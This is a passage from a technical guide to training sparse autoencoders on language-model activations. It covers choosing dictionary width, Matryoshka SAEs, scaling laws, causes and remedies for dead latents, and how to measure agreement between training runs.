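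On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was much higher in SAEs of width 4,096 or less than in wider ones, and L0 had little effect by comparison. The measure was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested, but this is weaker evidence because the measure subtracts only the shift expected along random directions. New latents point in directions that are common in the activations, and ordinary training noise probably moves the old latents along those directions too.

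A trainer therefore can't avoid both problems by adjusting the width. Narrow SAEs hedge more, and wide ones absorb more.

### Stitching SAEs together and taking latents apart

Some researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity.

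Their test of completeness, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, matching each latent in the larger SAE to the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. For 657 of the 1,536 latents, the best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Adding one of these latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. One example is a latent for the phrase "make sure", whose best match has a similarity of only about 0.3.

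The other 879 latents resemble latents already in the small SAE. Adding one of them usually makes reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represents the same information twice. They have to replace the corresponding latents instead. Since the small SAE has only 768 latents, at least 111 of the 879 must have the same closest match as another of the 879, as expected if latents split.

Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but it can't show that the largest one is complete. Reconstruction was still improving at 98,304 latents.

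To test whether latents are atomic, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

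Sparsity encourages latents that represent combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one fires.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the "Einstein" latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. Decomposing the directions also doesn't show how the model computes. GPT-2 could store Einstein as a single item whose direction happens to be near those for Germany and physics. The result is good evidence that the latents of a wide SAE share simpler components, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses those components as units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise trying several widths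 and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to provide several widths at once. In the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK selects the active ones as usual.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, and the SAE records the squared error.
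3. It repeats this with the first 6,144 latents, then 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536.
4. The loss is the sum of the five errors, plus the usual extra term for dead latents.

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \Big\| x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i v_i \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

In the "short" example, suppose the "S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is in the last group. Without absorption, the first reconstruction contains u₁ and lacks only u₂, so its error is 1. With full absorption, the "S" latent does not fire, so the first reconstruction contains neither direction and its error is 2. The same happens at every level that excludes the "short" latent, so the loss now penalizes absorption heavily.

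At an L0 of 40, the results on Gemma-2-2B were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE isolated concepts better than other SAEs in tests that remove a few latents and check which classifiers fail. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, nearly all of its scores improved or held steady, while those of other SAEs often got worse. Its automated interpretability scores were similar to those of other SAEs. At larger L0s, replacing Gemma's activations with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about equally for both kinds of SAE. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five levels took about 50% longer.

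Synthetic data supports this result. In *SynthSAEBench*, a Matryoshka SAE had the best F1 score, 0.88, even though its reconstruction was poor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ranking when they varied the features' correlations, frequencies and hierarchy.

The inner levels increase hedging, though, because each is in effect a narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* suggests giving them less weight. In a general latent's encoder, absorption subtracts some of the specific feature and hedging adds some, so the two can roughly cancel. In tests on Gemma-2-2B with ten seeds per setting, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one scored better than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE on probing, splitting and one of two concept-removal tests. But heavier inner levels did better on the other concept-removal test, and one set of weights can't balance absorption and hedging for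 every pair of features.

The Matryoshka SAE also requires choosing several widths instead of one. The sizes above start at 2,048, while those in the hedging experiments started at 128, and neither paper gives a principle for choosing them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested losses also don't guarantee that separate runs find the same features.

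### Scaling laws

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic studied how the loss falls with width and compute. For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as a function of the width m and the number of active latents k:

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Increasing the width does not reduce the second term, which sets a floor on the loss. At k = 32 the floor is 0.20, and the formula gives a total loss of 0.47 for 32,768 latents, 0.36 for a million and 0.30 for 16.8 million. Each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the loss above the floor.

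The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as m^0.65, where m is the SAE's width, and compute per token grows roughly in proportion to m. Doubling the width therefore about triples the total compute. A trainer with a fixed budget can use such curves to avoid an SAE that is too wide to train properly. But the curves fall smoothly, so they don't show which dictionary size is right. Larger language models also need wider SAEs to reach the same error. Even with 16 million latents, substituting the SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

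Gao and colleagues also found that their measures of latent quality generally improved with width, which seems to conflict with the later results on Gemma. One reason may be that none of their measures tests for absorption. Their probes also used pre-activations, so a latent could score well even when it narrowly missed the top k.

### Description length

Another approach is to choose the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations, as Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in 2024. A description lists which latents fire and how strongly. Naming one latent out of m takes log₂ m bits, so doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. By this measure, a wider dictionary is better only if it saves more bits than it adds, for example by using fewer active latents.

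To compare the GPT-2 SAEs, whose errors differ, we can also count the bits needed to store the error. If the error behaves like random noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, reducing it from E₁ to E₂ saves (768/2) log₂(E₁/E₂) bits:

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Bits saved by the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 61 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 52 |
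| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 52 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 33 |

Each doubling adds about 43 bits before savings are counted, so the description is shortest at 49,152 latents. This result depends heavily on the noise assumption. If the error occupies only half as many dimensions, all the savings halve and none of these doublings shortens the description.

The "Einstein" latent that broke down into simpler parts came from the selected SAE. A composite latent shortens the description if its parts often occur together, so the criterion doesn't favour atomic latents.

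### Curved features that use up latents

All of these guides assume that a wider SAE keeps finding new features. In the simplest model, where every feature is a single direction, an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, so a wider one does find more. This roughly matches Anthropic's 2024 finding on Claude 3 Sonnet that SAEs learn concepts in order of frequency.

Some features may be curves or surfaces. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle in GPT-2's activations. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that an SAE trained on points from a circle could keep lowering its loss by placing dozens of latents around the circle, each covering a smaller arc. For some higher-dimensional shapes, the loss was still falling with thousands of latents.

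The paper works out how an SAE should divide its latents. It assumes that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as

$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

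It's unclear whether real SAEs behave this way, since nobody knows α or β for a language model. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real features' strengths probably do, the SAEs stopped adding latents early. Near-identical decoder directions can suggest that many latents share one curved feature, but latents can share one without having near-identical directions. For example, if 24 latents are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.966.

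For a model like Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka SAE with 16,000 to 65,000 latents is a reasonable starting point. A wider one makes sense if the concept of interest is rare and no latent for it appears. If a latent does appear, a linear probe for the same concept is a useful comparison, because inputs where the probe detects the concept but the latent doesn't activate may be cases of absorption.

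## Latents that stop firing during training

A latent that never fires uses memory and compute without improving the reconstruction. Researchers usually count a latent as dead once it has gone ten million tokens without firing, a convention that Gao and colleagues took from Anthropic. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing over that span, so some latents counted as dead just fire rarely.

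### Why a silent latent stays silent

The gradients of the squared error with respect to a latent's decoder direction and its pre-activation are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2 f_i\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\,v_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\;\sigma'(z_i)$$

With a ReLU, σ′(z_i) is 1 when z_i is positive and 0 when it is negative. The encoder's weights and bias affect the loss only through z_i. When a latent doesn't fire, f_i and σ′(z_i) are both zero, so none of its weights change.

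Suppose a latent's pre-activation ranges from −3 to 0.2 over the data, and one large update lowers its bias by 0.5. The range becomes −3.5 to −0.3, and the latent no longer fires on anything. Raising the bias by 0.1 wouldn't change the loss, so gradient descent doesn't raise it. An L1 penalty makes the problem worse because it pushes a latent's activation down whenever the latent fires and never pushes it up.

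With TopK, a latent can also die by always ranking below the top k, because it then gets no gradient and never learns. For example, if k = 2 and the pre-activations are 9, 7 and 6, the latent at 6 gets no gradient on that input, even though its pre-activation is positive.

A dead latent can still start firing again because the rest of the SAE keeps changing. Other latents' pre-activations may fall until the dead latent reaches the top k, or the decoder bias may shift until its pre-activation becomes positive.

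### How many latents die

The best-known figures come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the dictionary 32 times as wide gave only 11 times as many live latents. The widest SAE still had by far the most live latents, so a high share of dead latents wastes compute but doesn't by itself make a dictionary worse than a smaller one.

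A month earlier, Conerly and colleagues had reported that fewer than 1% of latents died under the recipe that Templeton and colleagues then used. Their published results came from one-layer and four-layer models, with 131,072 latents, so the low death rate is weak evidence about large models.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died on GPT-2 small without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% died in their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4.

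Recent papers still report widely varying rates of dead latents. *Aligned Training* reports about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, and almost none with its own training method. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings for medical search. With 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings, 29% were dead when 64 latents were active per input (k = 64), 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. The rate fell as k rose because each latent has more chances to learn when more are active per input.

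### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by periodically reinitialising them:

1. Find the latents that have not fired for a large number of steps.
2. Find inputs that the SAE currently reconstructs badly.
3. Reset each dead latent's encoder weights to match one of those inputs, then continue training.

The new latent initially fires on something the dictionary is missing. When Gao and colleagues used resampling for their ReLU baselines, they resampled four times per run, every 12,500 or 25,000 steps. These baselines ended with a similar number of dead latents to their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

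The main drawback of resetting dead latents is extra training, because the loss has to settle after each reset. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes runs of around 20 hours with about 50,000 latents, a billion tokens and three resets.

Resampling can also destabilise SAEs with learned thresholds. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traced a collapse in reconstruction on SmolLM3-3B to resampled latents. Resetting the latents' thresholds along with their weights suppressed the collapse.

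### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic introduced ghost gradients in a short research note, *Ghost Grads*. The method gives dead latents a gradient at every step:

1. Compute the reconstruction error x − x̂ as usual.
2. Run the SAE again using only the latents that have been silent for two million tokens, with an exponential in place of the ReLU.
3. Scale the result to half the length of the reconstruction error.
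4. Compute the squared difference between the two, scale it to the size of the main loss, and add it to that loss.

Both scale factors are constants in the gradient computation. The exponential has a positive value and slope even when the pre-activation is negative, so dead latents still receive a gradient. Since their output initially has a smaller norm than the error it is trained to match, the gradient tends to raise their pre-activations until they fire.

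Ghost gradients often left no dead latents at all, but they roughly doubled the compute. Jermyn and Templeton argued that the method could still be worthwhile, because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. On GPT-2 small, switching to ghost gradients let the *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders* project train on 300 million tokens instead of a billion. The project later issued a correction saying that it had also made its dictionary smaller, which can itself reduce the number of dead latents.

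Anthropic soon lost confidence in ghost gradients. In a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Tom Conerly reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the training loss worse. The method also made little difference on larger models. By March 2024, Conerly and colleagues had found that other changes and bug fixes made several earlier interventions unnecessary, and in April they used neither ghost gradients nor resampling.

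### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues developed a cheaper relative of ghost gradients, often called AuxK:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for ten million tokens.
2. On each input, select the 512 flagged latents with the largest pre-activations.
3. Decode them into a vector ê, which serves as an estimate of the main error e = x − x̂.
4. Add a small multiple of the remaining error to the loss:

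$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

An auxiliary loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. This adds only about 10% more compute, because the main reconstruction has already computed the pre-activations. Gao and colleagues set the number of dead latents used in this loss to a power of two near half the activation's dimension, and weight the loss by 1/32. They report that results are not very sensitive to either choice. Since the error shrinks during training, they normalise the auxiliary loss separately for each token. The auxiliary loss occasionally produced NaNs in their largest runs.

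In a test on GPT-2 small with two million latents and k = 32, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell, so an early spike is no reason to stop a run. Either the auxiliary loss or starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose was enough to produce this decline.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, the loss also cut the number of dead latents on Gemini embeddings from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128. The 95% interval around the 38 was ±116, so the results must have varied considerably across the three seeds.

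Reviving dead latents can be slow when k is small. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, dead latents took much longer to revive in the sparser SAEs, and some of those SAEs never revived all of them, even with 512 auxiliary latents.

### Anthropic's penalty and starting biases

The January 2025 recipe from Conerly and colleagues uses two other measures. One is a small penalty on every latent that does not fire:

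$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\; \theta_i - z_i)\,\|v_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

The penalty raises z_i and lowers θ_i whenever z_i is below the threshold θ_i. The published formula has f_i in place of z_i, but this is almost certainly a mistake. A latent that never fires always has f_i = 0, so the published formula would give its encoder no gradient. The team also calls the term the "pre-act loss", which suggests that it uses the pre-activation z_i.

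The penalty's weight can be tiny because almost every latent is inactive on almost every input, so the small gradients add up. Adam also divides each gradient by its typical recent size. Once a dead latent's earlier gradients have decayed out of Adam's averages, the penalty supplies the only gradient, and the latent's bias can move by nearly a full learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the bias would rise by 1 in about 5,000 steps.

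Unlike the auxiliary loss, the penalty doesn't depend on what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It moves a dead latent's encoder towards the average input until the latent fires, and then the reconstruction loss trains it. Conerly and colleagues found the penalty extremely helpful but published no measurements of its effect.

The other measure sets the encoder biases before training so that each latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of a sample of inputs. With 131,072 latents, this is 7.6% of inputs. In practice, the trainer can find the pre-activation value q_i that latent i exceeds on 7.6% of the sample and set

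$$b_{enc,i} = \theta_i - q_i$$

About 10,000 latents then fire on each input at the start of training, and the slowly rising sparsity penalty reduces that number. Every latent can therefore learn something before competition begins. The rule needs adjusting for a small dictionary, since with 4,096 latents it would require each one to fire on 244% of inputs, which is impossible.

### Spurious minima

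These remedies work to varying degrees, but there is less agreement on why latents die. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) argues that training gets stuck in spurious minima, where the gradient is zero although a better dictionary exists.

In the example, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally common and never occur together. The SAE has two latents, and only one may fire at a time. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), so it fires at 1 on both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½). Latent 2 has zero weights and is dead. The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total.

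Latent 1's decoder direction is already the best compromise between the two features. Changing how strongly it fires doesn't reduce the error either, because the error on each feature is perpendicular to (½, ½). Training therefore leaves the weights unchanged, although a dictionary with one latent per feature would have no error. Resampling can fix this. If latent 2 gets encoder weights slightly longer than (0, 1), it fires on the second feature in place of latent 1, which can then specialise in the first.

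Tang and colleagues prove that such points are widespread. They consider patterns in which each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. For every such pattern that an encoder can produce, there is a point with that pattern and a positive loss where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. When there are at least as many latents as features, at least one latent responds to no feature and is therefore dead.

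The theorem shows that traps exist, but not that training usually ends up in one. It also relies on an approximation in which each input contains at most one feature. The bound on the approximation's error is n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, C is the largest possible reconstruction error and 1 − S is the largest probability that a given feature is present. If that probability is 1/n, the bound equals C, so it guarantees nothing. The bound becomes useful only when most inputs contain no features, but language models seem to represent many features at once.

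Tang and colleagues also tested resampling on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 131,072 latents and about 123 million tokens. A run with resampling after 5,000 steps reached a lower final loss than one without. This is good evidence that resampling helps, but weak evidence that spurious minima are why latents die. Reviving latents should lower the loss whatever made them stop firing, and the comparison includes loss curves but no counts of dead latents.

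### Unstable codes in dictionaries of similar directions

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes latents that stop firing to dictionaries whose directions are too similar. For any fixed dictionary, each input has an ideal sparse code, the set of activations that best trades off reconstruction error against sparsity. If two directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can switch the ideal code from one latent to the other.

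Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Moving the input from one direction to the other changes it by only 0.14, but the ideal code changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, or ten times as far. An SAE's encoder is a single linear map followed by a simple cutoff, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that it can't change its output that abruptly, so some latents never start firing.

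Their remedy, the adaptive elastic-net SAE, uses a ReLU with two penalties. One is on the squared activations and makes the ideal code change more smoothly. The other is an L1 penalty that weights each latent separately, based on a running average of its activation.

They compared this SAE with TopK on synthetic data, where every direction shares a common component, and on two language models:

| Data | L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
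|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, coherence 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic, coherence 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The L0 values for the elastic net are approximate. Coherence here is the expected cosine similarity between pairs of directions.

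Neither SAE in the comparison used an auxiliary loss or resampling. This isolates the effect of the penalties, but TopK SAEs are normally trained with an auxiliary loss, so the table doesn't show that the elastic net beats current practice. The elastic net also explained less variance than TopK on both language models. At an L0 of 128 on Llama, it had about 80,000 live latents to TopK's 26,000, yet its reconstruction was much worse, so live latents aren't necessarily useful.

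It's also unclear why the elastic net works. Chaudhry and colleagues say its adaptive weights penalise highly active latents more strongly, but their formula gives these latents a weight as low as 0.01 and silent ones a weight as high as 10. Because the formula penalises silent latents more, the method needs a warm-up period to stop latents from dying early. The squared penalty, or the absence of TopK's competition, may account for much of the gain.

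### Activations far from zero

A simpler explanation has stronger evidence behind it, at least outside language models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that many latents are dead before training begins, because the average activation μ is far from zero. A latent's pre-activation at the start has a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

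$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets about +10 from it and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

The paper measures the problem by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each entry. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of latents dead at the start is roughly

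$$\text{ReLU: } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \text{TopK: } \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \quad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)$$

for a test on 100,000 inputs. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, a γ of 3 gives 8% dead under ReLU and 84% under TopK. At a γ of 15, as in the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, the figures are 39% and 98%.

Across 454 model-layer combinations, γ had a rank correlation with the initial death rate of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. Subtracting the mean from the activations cut initial deaths from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none on the protein model ESM3. This is much better evidence than a correlation because subtracting the mean removes the supposed cause and changes nothing else.

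Training revives dead latents only slowly. Latents that lose the TopK competition recover as their competitors shrink, and the auxiliary loss speeds this up. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations can recover only as the decoder bias learns the mean. At high γ, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps, and the auxiliary loss didn't help them. Gao and colleagues avoid much of the problem by initializing the decoder bias to the geometric median of a sample of activations. Anthropic's bias initialization should also help, because it offsets the constant part separately for each latent.

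A large mean could also explain the most dramatic result of Chaudhry and colleagues. Their synthetic directions all share a component, so if feature strengths are positive, the activations have a large mean. With 16 features of strength 1 and a coherence of 0.9, γ is about 12, and the TopK formula predicts that 96% of 1,024 latents start out dead. They measured 97.7% at the end of training. The match may be partly luck, because varying strengths would lower γ and a well-chosen decoder bias would cancel the mean. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with centred activations to separate the effect of similar directions from that of a large mean.

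Most language models have a small enough γ to avoid this problem. The outlier study could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model it tested, so dead latents in very wide dictionaries on such models probably have other causes. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a finite training run contains too few relevant inputs for some specialised latents.

### Activations that fill only part of the space

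Centring doesn't help when most of the variation lies in a few directions. The documentation for OpenMOSS's open training library, *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, warns that dead latents are common on attention outputs, which occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions. A randomly chosen direction therefore lies partly outside the subspace they occupy.

Restricting activations to a subspace with 60% of the dimensions shouldn't by itself cause many latents to die, since a random direction still has about 77% of its length inside the subspace. Uneven variance within the subspace probably causes more of the deaths. If a handful of directions hold most of the variance, the latents that happen to align with them will be among the top K on nearly every input.

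OpenMOSS recommends using principal component analysis to find the directions with the most variance, then initialising all decoder directions within the subspace they span. For 768-dimensional activations, it suggests a subspace of 384 dimensions as a baseline. The outlier study found that whitening eliminated the dead latents that remained after centring in some protein and genomic models. Whitening also changes which errors the training loss penalises most, because errors in weak directions then count as much as errors in strong ones.

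### Latents that only look dead

Some latents fire so rarely that they contribute almost nothing, but often enough that they don't count as dead under the usual definition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found such latents in Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at low L0 on their synthetic benchmark. An auxiliary loss that acts only on latents that haven't fired for a fixed period can miss them. A modified auxiliary loss helped, which suggests that Matryoshka scores drop at low L0 because of poor training rather than the nested design.

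The cluster of rare latents can be large. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found no dead latents in its SAE, but more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

Whether a latent fires too rarely depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of m latents, the average latent fires on a fraction L0/m of tokens. With an L0 of 50, that is about one token in 80 for 4,096 latents and one in 335,000 for 16.8 million. A latent that fires once in 20,000 tokens is therefore suspiciously rare in the smaller dictionary, but fires unusually often for the larger one. Reading some of the texts on which rare latents fire can help distinguish latents that represent specific concepts from noise.

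### Latents that fire almost always

The opposite symptom is a latent that fires on a large share of all tokens. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, eight latents that fire on every token leave only 24 active slots per token for all the others.

Always-on latents are sometimes clearly a product of the settings. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with a large k can learn the k directions that explain the most variance and use them on every input. On GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the first signs of this appeared around k = 256, and there were many always-on latents at k = 512. The latents at k = 512 were also noticeably less interpretable. An L0 of 200 may suit Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, but on GPT-2 small it is uncomfortably close to the range where this problem starts. A large mean activation also produces always-on latents, because latents aligned with the mean fire on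 every input.

But some properties are present on almost every token. For example, every token has a position in the text, and a model may represent that position as a direction. Gao and colleagues also describe dense features that recur across their GPT-2 small SAEs, which is easier to explain if those latents reflect something in the model. This recurrence isn't conclusive, though, because a large mean in the model's activations would also affect every run.

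Removing every dense latent would therefore be a mistake. It is better to subtract the mean, lower k and retrain, then check which dense latents remain. One that disappears was probably an artefact, while one that remains and whose strength tracks something identifiable, such as position, probably represents a real feature.

### What to log

Before training, it's worth computing γ and running the untrained SAE on about 100,000 tokens. For each silent latent, the largest pre-activation shows whether it never rises above zero or is positive but too small to be selected. During training, it helps to track the share of latents silent for ten million tokens, a histogram of firing frequencies on a logarithmic scale, and the number of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The histogram gives an earlier warning than the share of silent latents, because at a batch size of 4,096 tokens, no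 latent can have been silent for ten million tokens in the first 2,441 steps.

| Reading | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many latents silent before training, with only negative pre-activations | Large mean activation | Subtract the mean, or start the decoder bias there |
| Many latents silent before training, with some positive pre-activations | Large mean if γ is high, otherwise variance in few directions | Centre first, then start the decoder in the active subspace or whiten |
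| Latents healthy at first, then a sudden lasting rise in deaths | Learning rate too high, or sparsity penalty rising too fast | Lower the rate, lengthen the warm-up |
| Early spike in deaths, then a slow fall | Normal recovery with an auxiliary loss | Train longer, especially if k is small |
| Deaths increase sharply with width | Too few tokens or too little gradient per latent | Add the auxiliary loss, train longer or use a narrower dictionary |
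| Few deaths, but many latents far below a frequency of L0/m | Nearly dead latents that escape the auxiliary loss | Flag latents as dead sooner, or raise L0 |
| Many latents firing on over 10% of tokens | L0 too close to the activation's dimension, or a large mean | Lower L0, centre the activations, then inspect the survivors |

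## Measuring how far two training runs agree

Two SAEs trained with the same settings on the same activations can reconstruct equally well and still contain different latents. L0, explained variance and the number of dead latents don't measure this difference, because each describes a single run. Anyone who plans to interpret individual latents should know how many of them would also appear in a second run.

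The usual procedure is:

1. Train at least two SAEs that differ only in their seed. Using the same data in the same order leaves the starting weights as the only difference.
2. Remove dead latents and scale every decoder direction to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each latent in the first run and each latent in the second.
4. Pair each latent in the first run with a counterpart in the second.
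5. Report the mean similarity of the pairs, the share of pairs above a threshold (usually 0.7), or both.

Step 4 is necessary because latents have no fixed order. Shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change the function it computes, but comparing the latents by index before and after would make the whole dictionary appear to have changed.

Papers differ on step 2. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) drops any latent whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. Many papers keep every latent, so their scores partly depend on how many latents died.

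### Pairing the latents

The simplest pairing gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other run. The alternative is a one-to-one pairing π that maximises the total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, can find:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(v_i,\, v'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Suppose two latents in run A have these similarities to two latents in run B:

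| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour pairing matches both A1 and A2 to B1 and leaves B2 unpaired, with a mean similarity of 0.875. One-to-one pairing can match A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.20, or A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. The second option has the higher total, so it is the one selected, with a mean of 0.825.

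The choice of matching method hardly matters in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer one-to-one pairing but found essentially the same fraction of shared latents with both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents matched by each method, where 1 means the sets are identical.

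The methods differ much more in running time and memory. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports in a blog post that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory for 131,000 latents. Its running time grows with the cube of the width, so 32,768 latents should take less than ten minutes. Nearest neighbours are a sensible choice for anything much wider, because a program can compute the similarities in blocks and keep only the largest value for each latent.

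### Scoring the pairs

The mean similarity and the share above 0.7 can give very different impressions:

| Ten pairs | Mean similarity | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.98, four at 0.45 | 0.77 | 60% |
| All at 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

The means differ by only 0.08, but one comparison suggests that most of the dictionary is reproducible and the other suggests that none of it is. A histogram of the similarities would show this difference and takes no extra computation.

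Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the mean. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average absolute cosine similarity after one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(v_i,\, v'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

The absolute value comes from independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. Sign matters in an SAE because latents have non-negative activations, so reversing a latent's direction reverses its effect. With the absolute value, two latents pointing in exactly opposite directions would count as a perfect match. This is probably rare among close matches, but the signed version is safer.

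Paulo and Belrose use a stricter version of the share. They match encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. They chose this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents that the two matchings pair differently. Those latents had an average similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.72 for latents paired the same way in both.

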